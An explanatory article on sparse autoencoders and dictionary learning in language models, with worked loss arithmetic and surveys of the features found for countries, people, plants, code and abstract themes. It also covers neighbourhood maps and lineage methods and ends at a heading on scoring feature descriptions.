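# Place names, species and other concepts found in language models by sparse decomposition

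## Features, concepts and dictionaries

Sparse decomposition methods split a language model's internal activity into many separate parts, which researchers call features. Many features respond to one recognisable property of the text, such as a mention of Belgium or a passage in Arabic script. Together, a model's features form a rough catalogue of what it distinguishes, including places, species, grammatical forms and many things that have no ready name. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that researchers train on the activity of a finished language model.

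### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token, and each layer turns the vectors from the layer below into new ones. An activation is the vector the model computes inside one layer for a piece of text. Its numbers have no labels, and the model's design fixes how many there are. Pythia-70M, a small open research model, has 512 per token in its main internal stream, and the basic version of BERT, an older model, has 768.

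A concept sometimes corresponds to a single neuron, meaning one position in the vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image models match a concept cleanly, but that this seems rare in large language models, where a neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so a high value on it did not show which of the four was in the text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

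### Concepts as directions

An activation of 512 numbers is an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a pattern of values across many neurons in fixed proportions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to such directions. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language software assigned to single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". When a text involves several concepts, the activation should then be the sum of their directions, each multiplied by a strength. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes this exact. In slightly different notation, its formula is

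$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\,d_i,$$

where $x$ is the activation, the $d_i$ are the directions and the strengths $z_i$ are zero or positive. $M$ is the total number of directions, and on any one text at most $K$ of the strengths differ from zero.

Whether real models follow the formula is an open question. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) stresses that the hypothesis is still unproven and cites work on features that do not reduce to a single direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A method that looks only for single directions would presumably split a multidimensional feature into pieces or miss it.

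Some neurons are mixed because the directions for concepts don't line up with the neuron axes. If the direction for Korean text is at an angle to these axes, several neurons contribute to it, and each of them also contributes to other directions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) lists such rotation among the causes of polysemantic neurons. A rotation alone would be easy to undo by turning the axes until each concept had its own coordinate. This no longer works when the model has more directions than the activation has dimensions, which is called superposition.

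### Superposition

A 512-dimensional space has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more if the angles can be slightly off. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if a linear operation must be able to read each one back out.

Superposition causes interference. When directions overlap a little, one active feature produces faint false signals of several others. This does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning absent from most texts, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together and a non-linear step can cut off the false signals. Rare features are therefore natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less overlap, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Belgium, osmium and the liverworts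 are rare in ordinary text, so one would expect to find concepts like these in superposition.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a toy network. They generated inputs with 20 artificial features, each counting less toward the score than the one before, and trained the network to compress them into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the five most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. A purely linear version never stored extra features. They said it was very unclear what carries over from such small networks to real ones.

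A mixed neuron is also weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one binary neuron and four equally frequent situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model splits its probability between two tokens in every situation, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the mixed neuron even though the model has no superposition.

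### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of directions, the task is to recover both the directions and their strengths from the activations alone. When there are more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write any one activation as a sum, and only the requirement that few features be active narrows them down.

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes a strength for every feature:

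$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ holds the weights for one feature. Multiplying them with the entries of $x$ and adding up gives a raw score, the bias in $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts that score up or down, and the function ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. Strengths are therefore never negative, and a feature whose score stays too low is simply off. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

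$$\hat{x}=b_{\mathrm{dec}}+\sum_i z_i\,d_i.$$

The full set of features is the dictionary. Training adjusts both halves over a very large number of activations (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues) so as to make this loss small:

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths times a number $\lambda$ that the researcher picks, so every active feature adds to the loss. The autoencoder could reduce this penalty by making all strengths tiny and all directions long. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by holding every direction at length 1. The autoencoder is trained without labels, such as a list of countries. People or other language models add any names for the features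 afterwards.

In an invented example of the arithmetic, each activation has four numbers and the dictionary has six features. For simplicity, the encoder's weights for each feature are the same as that feature's direction, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is zero. The activation to rebuild is (2.0, 1.2, 2.0, 1.0).

| Feature | Direction | Raw score | Bias | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3.1 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
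| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.2 | −2.0 | 0 |

Only features 1 and 2 are active. Three times the direction of feature 1 plus 0.8 times that of feature 2 gives (1.9, 1.1, 1.9, 1.1). Every entry is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.04. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76 and the loss is 0.80. Dropping feature 2 would cut the penalty by 0.16 but raise the squared error to 0.84, for a loss of 1.44. Feature 5 shows interference. Its raw score of 2.0 arises almost entirely because its direction overlaps with those of the two active features, and its large negative bias removes that score.

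The example also shows a known defect of the L1 penalty, which makes the strengths a little too low. Strengths of 3.1 and 0.9 would fit the activation better, halving the squared error to 0.02, but the penalty would rise to 0.80 and the total to 0.82. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input and sets all others to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone. With $k=2$ and the biases in the table, the toy autoencoder would keep the same two features, and no penalty would lower their strengths.

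TopK lets the researcher set the number of active features directly, whereas the L1 version requires tuning $\lambda$ by trial and error. Gao and colleagues also found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the plain L1 version at equal sparsity, by a margin that grew with dictionary size. Later designs let the number of active features vary between inputs. BatchTopK sets a total for a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold above which a feature activates.

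A dictionary can reconstruct activations better without having better features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation could reconstruct them all perfectly with one active feature per input, but it would be useless as a description.

The same method also works on the step from one activation to the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes transcoders, which take a layer's input and learn to produce its output through sparse features.

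### Measuring dictionaries and features

The nominal size of a dictionary can mislead, because some features stop responding to any input during training. Researchers commonly count a feature as dead if it stays at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported that about 65% of the 34 million features in their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, mainly by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

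Explained variance measures how much of the activations a dictionary rebuilds. The yardstick is the laziest possible reconstruction, which returns the average activation every time. If that has a mean squared error of 20 and the autoencoder has one of 7, the autoencoder leaves 7/20 of the variance unexplained and explains 65%. (Templeton and colleagues report at least that much for each of their dictionaries.)

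For comparing two directions $u$ and $v$, the standard measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In the toy dictionary, features 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0, and features 1 and 5 have one of 0.5. The threshold for treating two directions as similar depends on the material. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found that two directions among word vectors tended to look alike to human readers when their cosine similarity was above 0.85 and quite different when it was below 0.5. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions have a cosine similarity near 0.

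To ask how well a feature matches a concept, one counts. Take 1,000 sentences, 50 of which mention Belgium, and a feature that is active on 40 sentences, 36 of them about Belgium. Precision is the share of the feature's active cases that are right, 36/40 or 0.90. Recall is the share of the concept's cases that the feature catches, 36/50 or 0.72. F1 combines the two,

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

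which here gives 0.80. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute, since a feature that never fires would be right on 950 of the 1,000 sentences.

The roles swap when a written description of a feature is tested, because the description is then judged by how well it predicts the feature's activity. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" has excellent recall because it covers every case where the feature is active, but poor precision because it also predicts activity on every other "stop".

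### From word vectors to language models

The mathematics of sparse decomposition is older than language models. Olshausen and Field used sparse coding in neuroscience in 1997, and Faruqui and colleagues applied it to word vectors in 2015. Arora and colleagues then decomposed 300-dimensional word vectors into about 2,000 directions, using at most five for each word. They split "tie" into directions whose nearest neighbours were words about clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, mistakenly, opera singers.

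A word vector is the same wherever the word occurs, but activations change with context. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) decomposed activations instead, using one dictionary learned for all the layers of BERT. They found directions for African names, for American places written as "city, state", and for "left" in the sense of leaving. By layer 4, a simple classifier using only the strength of the "left" direction could tell the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 of 96.5%, about the same as a version of BERT trained for the task (96.3%).

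Yun and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for each activation. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues used a trained encoder instead, which gave the sparse autoencoder its present form. Bricken and colleagues chose an encoder because it can handle far more data and because a stronger method than an encoder might find features that the language model itself cannot read. Both groups studied small models. Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues used a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on it, and studied one of 4,096 closely. Dictionaries with millions of features followed within a year.

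### Three different claims

"The model has a Belgium feature" can mean that some feature responds to Belgium, that the model uses that feature, or that Belgium is one entry in a dictionary that contains every country feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions and insist that evidence for one kind of claim does not count as evidence for another.

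Counting tokens shows whether a feature responds to a concept. Bricken and colleagues tested a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature did not fire on some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", which activated another Arabic feature instead.

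Such counts do not show whether the model uses the feature. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, so a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that does not affect the model's output. To test this, Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero while the model ran, and the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse.

A successful edit does not prove that the model normally uses the edited direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which the direction had two components. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, which changed the answer through a pathway the model had not been using. Edits can also miss a feature that the model does use, because a model with a spare pathway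 may work as before when that feature is set to zero.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish. Testing a single feature doesn't measure it, since finding a good feature for Belgium doesn't indicate that there is one for Luxembourg. Templeton and colleagues state that their set of features is incomplete. Gaps are also hard to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a search for a feature may fail because of the part of the model under study, the constraints on the dictionary, the autoencoder's training text, or the encoder.

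## Kinds of concepts found by inspecting dictionaries

To find out what a dictionary contains, researchers start by picking a feature, sorting a large sample of text by how strongly the feature responds, reading the top passages and writing down what they have in common. Often a language model reads the passages and proposes the label.

Three collections are especially useful for places, species and similar concepts. The first is a set of large dictionaries that the AI company Anthropic built for its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The second is Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features of open models. The third, from 2026, covers two embedding models, which are language models adapted to turn a whole text into one vector for search and comparison.

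### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model in early 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on it, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features, usually shortened to 1M, 4M and 34M. All three decompose activations from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, at the model's middle layer. The group expected to find abstract features there. The residual stream also has fewer numbers per token than the neuron layers, so training on it takes less compute.

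Fewer than 300 features are active on an average token. About 2% of features are dead in the 1M dictionary and 35% in the 4M dictionary, and the share is much higher in the 34M dictionary. The three dictionaries have roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live features, respectively.

Nobody can read 12 million features, so the group searched for particular ones. They gave the model a short prompt on a subject and looked at the most active features, using machine-written labels to speed up the reading. Features for punctuation or sentence structure often ranked near the top. To remove these, they used several prompts on the same subject, kept the features active on all of them, and dropped any that were also active on unrelated prompts. Much of the catalogue therefore reflects what the researchers thought to look for.

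### Places and streets

The 34M dictionary has features for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland, each strongly active only on references to that country. Many country features respond to descriptions as well as to the name. The texts that most strongly activate the Belgium feature include an explanation of which part of the country speaks Dutch, a headline about 500 days without a government, and a chat about waffles, chocolate and french fries. Those for Rwanda include remarks on its coltan exports and its ruler, Paul Kagame.

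Smaller places have features too. The 1M dictionary has one for California and one for Los Angeles. The texts that activate the Los Angeles feature most strongly include phone numbers with the area codes 323 and 213 and UCLA web addresses. Templeton and colleagues also found features for the San Francisco landmarks Alcatraz, the Presidio and the Golden Gate Bridge.

Other features each respond to a type of place. One in the 1M dictionary responds to tourist attractions such as the pyramids, the Alamo and the Louvre. Another responds to capital cities, and its top texts include mentions of Washington, Rabat and Tbilisi. A feature for transport infrastructure is active on tunnels, ferries, trains and even wormholes.

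A single place name activates several of these at once. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in the 34M dictionary were

- the feature for that particular bridge,
- one for the word "bridge" in several languages,
- one for phrases containing "Golden Gate",
- one for "Bridge" as part of a bridge's name, including the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke",
- and one for names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

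Only the first of the five features represents the geographic place. Searching only for features active on the name would have turned up all five.

The street example comes from a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Joseph Bloom trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the model's layer 1, and Neuronpedia has a page for each one. One language model labeled feature 469 "words related to specific street names", and another labeled it "references to specific streets". The feature is active on 0.011% of tokens, or about one in 9,000.

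The page also lists the next tokens that the feature's direction boosts most. "Street" comes first, in several spellings, followed by "fare", "cars", "Avenue" and "Station". A feature that fires on "Elm" and makes "Street" more likely would fit both the labels and this list. But "fare" and "cars" look like the endings of "thoroughfare" and "streetcars", so the feature may have as much to do with completing words as with streets, which would not be surprising in a layer so close to the input.

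### People

The 4M dictionary has features for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. Like the country features, they are active on descriptions and historical context. One of the top texts for the Franklin feature is about her X-ray image and the discovery it led to, and one for the Thatcher feature is a recollection of watching her enter Downing Street. Even the 1M dictionary has a feature for Kobe Bryant.

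*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* lists features for the musicians John Coltrane, Miles Davis, Eminem and Tupac Shakur in a dictionary for one of the embedding models. Sometimes several people share a feature, as Wynton and Branford Marsalis do.

### Plants, food and music

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* studies dictionaries for two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The dictionaries were trained on 90 million texts, and the largest for each model has 131,072 features. An embedding model produces one vector per text, so these features respond to a whole question, title or paragraph, while the Claude features respond to single tokens.

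Both dictionaries have a feature for *Astragalus* (milkvetches), a large genus of plants in the legume family. The Gemini feature has a strength of 0.165 on the title "Astragalus brauntonii", and the Nemotron feature has a strength of 0.151. Over many texts, the Pearson correlation between the two is 0.871. A correlation of 1 means the two strengths rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The feature covers the whole genus, so it would not distinguish one milkvetch species from another.

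Among the thirty texts shown, the Gemini feature activates most strongly (0.207) on the single word "Astragal", an architectural term for a moulding or a strip that seals a door. It also activates on a text about garage door gaskets (0.075) and a question (0.082) about divination with knucklebones, which the ancient Greeks called *astragaloi*. Spelling clearly plays a part, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the feature also activates on locoweed, an English name for some milkvetches, and on an Arabic name for one of the plants. The Nemotron feature doesn't activate on either the gasket text or the Arabic name.

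Other pairs of matching features show similar leaks. The last column gives a text on which at least one of the two features was active, though usually more weakly.

| Label of the shared feature | Correlation | Typical text | Stray text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurovision entries | 0.865 | Norway in the 1966 contest | Poland in the early Middle Ages |
| Sign languages | 0.802 | Lithuanian Sign Language | World Trade Organization |
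| Butter | 0.788 | weight of a stick of butter | West Buttercreek Airport |
| Mechanical bearings | 0.709 | history of the ball bearing | *Bearing an Hourglass*, a fantasy novel |
| Comments in source code | 0.667 | commenting out lines in Jupyter | commentaries on scripture |

Some of the stray texts share a word or a string of letters with the concept, and the Polish one shares the form of a title about a country. Someone who reads only the five or ten strongest texts will rarely see these cases, and so would think the labels fit the features better than they do.

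The Gemini dictionary has large families of features for food and music. Separate features respond to cheddar, mozzarella, blue cheeses, chorizo and baked potatoes, and another responds to potato cultivars such as Lapin Puikula, Golden Wonder and Umatilla Russet. The music features include ones for jazz, doom metal, Detroit techno and the song "Hey Jude".

### Code, lists and abstract themes

Several Claude 3 Sonnet features track elements of programming syntax. When Templeton and colleagues coloured Python code according to which of these features were active, the result looked like the syntax highlighting in a code editor. The features partly generalise to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell.

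Other code features are harder to describe by a set of tokens. One in the 1M dictionary fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, but not on typos in English prose, so the group labeled it "code error". They suspect that many other features represent other kinds of errors. Another feature responds to the names of functions that add numbers. When the group redefined a function called "bar" to call another function that adds, the feature fired on "bar", but it did not fire when "bar" called a function that multiplies.

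Some features are active at one particular position in a list, whatever the item is. In a prompt made up of lists, they are inactive throughout the first line, probably because nothing shows that the text consists of lists until the second line begins.

Abstract themes include inner conflict, sadness, the wish to be alone, and sarcasm. The texts that activate the feature for the wish to be alone use quite different words: one speaker needs some time to himself, another needs "space to think", and a third wants to be by herself for a bit. Such a feature is better evidence of abstraction than a country feature, where much of the activity comes from the country's name. It is also harder to check, because no list of tokens or titles defines which texts should count.

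### Languages and images

Many Claude 3 Sonnet features respond to the same concept in several languages. Templeton and colleagues took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features on each sentence. Similarly, in the embedding dictionaries, the Gemini feature for cheese is active on Japanese and French titles as well as English ones, and the feature for potatoes is active on a Russian title.

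The response to images is more surprising, since the Claude dictionaries were trained only on text. Claude 3 Sonnet itself accepts images, and it apparently uses some of the same directions for images and text. Some features with no particular content fired on almost any picture, so the group discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top remaining feature was the one for the bridge, followed by two for San Francisco places and phone numbers and one for landmarks and nature trails.

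Abstract features can carry over in the same way. A feature for insecure code was also active on images of people bypassing security measures. One for software backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program, responded to images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports colour features that respond to web colour codes, text and images. Some features are therefore not tied to one language or medium, but the researchers picked these examples, so they can't be used to estimate how common such features are.

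### Neighbouring features

Every feature has a direction, and some features point in nearly the same direction as others. Templeton and colleagues measured this closeness by cosine similarity and mapped neighbourhoods of similar features with UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. On such a map, which features belong to each group is more informative than the distance between far-apart groups.

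The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature are those for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are further out, followed by those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland. The neighbourhood also changes with dictionary size. In the 4M and 34M dictionaries, it includes a group of earthquake features that the 1M dictionary lacks, and the single San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary is replaced by eleven narrower ones in the 34M.

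The features near an immunology feature in the 1M dictionary are grouped by topic. One cluster concerns people with weak immune systems. Features for particular diseases, such as colds and flu, lie on one side of it, followed by immune responses and then the organs involved. Features for antibodies and other microscopic parts of the immune system lie on another side, followed by techniques such as vaccination. A cluster for immunity in the legal and social sense lies well away from all of these.

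The neighbourhood of the inner conflict feature has no clear clusters, but its parts differ in theme. Features for trade-offs are near those for opposing principles and legal conflicts, while features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are farther away.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* suggests that the clusters in these maps may come from the dictionary rather than from how the model organises its knowledge. Suppose the model has one direction for San Francisco and separate ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio. A dictionary limited to a few features per token can use one fewer by adding the San Francisco direction to each of the other two. The two learned directions are then similar because both contain the San Francisco direction. If this explanation is right, the similarity should fade in a larger dictionary with enough active features per text. The paper tested this on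 features for the first letters of a text, and the median cosine similarity between them was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072. This fits the explanation, but the result concerns spelling in an embedding model, and the paper did not run the same comparison on the San Francisco neighbourhood.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for more regular shapes. If a model has one direction for "capital of", the step from Austria to Vienna should match the step from Switzerland to Bern:

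$$v_{\text{Vienna}}-v_{\text{Austria}}\approx v_{\text{Bern}}-v_{\text{Switzerland}}.$$

The four points would then form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the two steps are parallel but differ in length. The group computed the differences between all pairs of feature directions in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2b, an open model from Google, and clustered similar differences, but found mostly noise.

Li and colleagues then turned to the model's own activations in an early layer, where many features stand for a single token anyway. The shapes were poor there too, partly because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words and length was the main source of variation. They removed such effects with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the projection that best separates labelled groups, in this case pairs of words with the same relation. Clear parallelograms and trapezoids then appeared.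 A method that uses the labels is bound to produce some improvement, so the before-and-after contrast slightly overstates the discovery. More importantly for a catalogue of features, the Austria and Switzerland figure shows the model's activations, and the search among dictionary features had found nothing like it.

Their result on larger clusters does concern dictionary features. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, ran 50,000 documents through the model, and counted how often each pair of features was active within the same block of 256 tokens. They then grouped the features using only these counts, not the features' directions. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

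The features' directions matched this grouping. A simple classifier predicted a feature's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions. In a separate test, the groups matched clusters based only on direction 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels did. These figures rule out chance, but they are a poor measure of how close the match is, because they grow with the number of features. The groups are also very coarse. They separate types of document, so a feature for Belgium could fall into any of the prose groups, depending on where people write about Belgium.

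### Lineages of broad and narrow features

Nearness in direction does not show which of two features is the broader. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gets at this by comparing when features are active. Take a possible parent $P$, such as potatoes, and a possible child $C$, such as hash browns. Let $n_P$ and $n_C$ be the numbers of texts on which each is active, and $n_{PC}$ the number on which both are. Two shares matter:

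$$\frac{n_{PC}}{n_C}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n_{PC}}{n_P}.$$

The left-hand share should be high because a text about hash browns is nearly always about potatoes. The right-hand share should be low, because potatoes come up in many other texts.

The method accepts a pair only if the child and the overlap each have at least 100 texts, the parent has more texts than the child, and the right-hand share is at most 0.50. The left-hand share must be at least five times the parent's overall rate of activity, which stops a feature that is active almost everywhere from being accepted as the parent of nearly every other feature. To correct for small samples, the method also requires the lower end of the left-hand share's 95% confidence interval to be at least 0.70. For a share of 0.90, the lower end is about 0.826 with 90 of 100 texts and 0.880 with 900 of 1,000.

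Suppose, with invented numbers, that the potato feature is active on 10,000 of 90 million texts, the hash brown feature on 400, and both on 340. The left-hand share is 340/400, or 0.85, and its lower end is 0.81. The right-hand share is 340/10,000, or 0.034. The potato feature is active on about one text in 9,000 overall, so 0.85 is thousands of times the base rate, and the pair passes easily.

In the Gemini dictionary of 131,072 features, 154,316 pairs met all the conditions. The method then deletes links that skip a generation. For example, if food is a parent of cheese and cheese is a parent of cheddar, the direct link from food to cheddar is redundant. Deleting these links left 114,762 parent-child pairs. A feature can have more than one parent, so the pairs form a network with overlapping lines of descent.

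The published examples include branches that run from food to potatoes to hash browns, and from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Burger King, Wendy's and Jack in the Box appear under fast food. Another branch under food leads through nutritional information to a feature for the standard notice that percent daily values are based on a 2,000-calorie diet. This feature falls under food because the notice occurs often in the training texts, always alongside nutritional facts, even though it is not a type of food.

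Some labels are less reliable than the links. The coding system Codex wrote the labels, and the researchers describe them as interpretations. Three of the five sample texts for the feature labelled "Nasi goreng", an Indonesian dish, are about Yangzhou fried rice, while a neighbouring feature labelled "Fried rice" has two texts about nasi goreng. The feature labelled "Patty Loveless / Vince Gill" has texts about Loveless and three other country singers, but none about Gill. The counts behind the links do not depend on the labels, so a wrong label does not change the structure, though it does make the family tree look more orderly than it is.

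The researchers also chose the branches by reading sample texts and keeping the branches they could interpret. The two published trees have 66 features, about 0.05% of the dictionary, joined by 64 of the 114,762 links. It is unknown how many of the remaining links would make sense to a reader.

### Public dictionaries

Anthropic has not disclosed Claude 3 Sonnet's size and has left the units off some of its plots. Outsiders also cannot run the model with its dictionaries attached, so, unlike with open models, they can check a claim about the Belgium feature only against the material Anthropic published.

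The largest recent release is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of dictionaries for all five sizes of the open model Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features for the output of the attention heads, the output of the neuron block, and the residual stream. Four depths in each model have dictionaries in more sizes, up to about a million features for the residual stream. Each dictionary also has a version adapted to the chat model. The licence lets anyone reuse the dictionaries with attribution.

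This allows comparisons that the Claude dictionaries do not. A researcher could look for milkvetches or Luxembourg at every layer of the same model, or see whether a place feature in the base model survives in the chat version. The release's demonstration, on Google DeepMind's Neuronpedia page *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers safety-relevant features in the 27-billion-parameter chat model but not geography or biology. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team has made basic research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

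*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides public layer-by-layer dictionaries for several versions of the Chinese models Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts on each token. It emphasizes practical uses in model development. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists public sets of transcoders for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3. Its subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise", so a catalogue drawn from those sets might partly duplicate what one would find by inspecting neurons directly.

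As more dictionaries have become public, the number of available features has so far grown more than the number of named places and species found. Neuronpedia can show a page with a machine-written label for each feature, but a label like "references to specific streets" is only a starting point for finding out which streets the feature responds to, in which languages, and with what exceptions.

### What browsing can and cannot show

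One good example is enough to show that a kind of feature exists. If the texts for feature 34M/5381828 are about Belgium, then at least one country has a feature in that dictionary. By browsing, researchers also find kinds of features they would not have predicted, such as those for list positions or the notice about daily values.

A gallery of example features gives almost no information about how common each kind of concept is. The 34M dictionary has about 12 million live features. If only one in a thousand responded cleanly to a recognisable concept, that would still be 12,000 features, more than enough to fill any gallery. The gallery would look the same if half of the live features did. Templeton and colleagues present their categories only as illustrations of what the dictionary contains.

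Gaps are even harder to see, partly because the usual search method can miss features that are present. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for the Lakers, California and Los Angeles all contributed to the answer, Sacramento. But the Lakers feature ranked 70th by strength over the prompt, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Anyone who read only the ten most active features would have concluded that the dictionary had no feature for California.

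A model may know a concept even if a thorough search of the dictionary finds no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. They could calculate that figure because they had a list of boroughs to check.

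## How a feature is named and how the name is tested

Training gives a feature a direction and an index number, such as 34M/31164353, but no name. A person or another language model has to supply the name, in this case "Golden Gate Bridge". The name is a hypothesis about which texts activate the feature, and often about how the feature affects the model's output. Any count of the boroughs, countries or plants in a dictionary relies on such names, so naming mistakes carry over into the count.

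### From passages to a description

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline in which language models write descriptions of features and test them.

The first step in naming the features was to run 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study, in blocks of 256, and record where each feature was active. The choice of text greatly affects how many features fire. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired on this sample, compared with only 1% on text closer to the dictionary's own training data. A feature for an obscure genus of plants could therefore go unnamed because the sample had no text about that genus.

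For each feature, they then showed 40 passages to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Each passage was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. For one feature, the passages included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and Llama's description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". At the prices of the time, describing a million features this way cost about $200. Such short passages work less well for features that depend on a longer stretch.

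The description also depends on which 40 passages the model gets. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages where the feature was most active, the descriptions were concise and fitted those passages well, but they often failed on passages where it was less active. When they used passages from the whole range of activity, the descriptions covered more cases, though some were too broad to mean much.

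### Scoring the description

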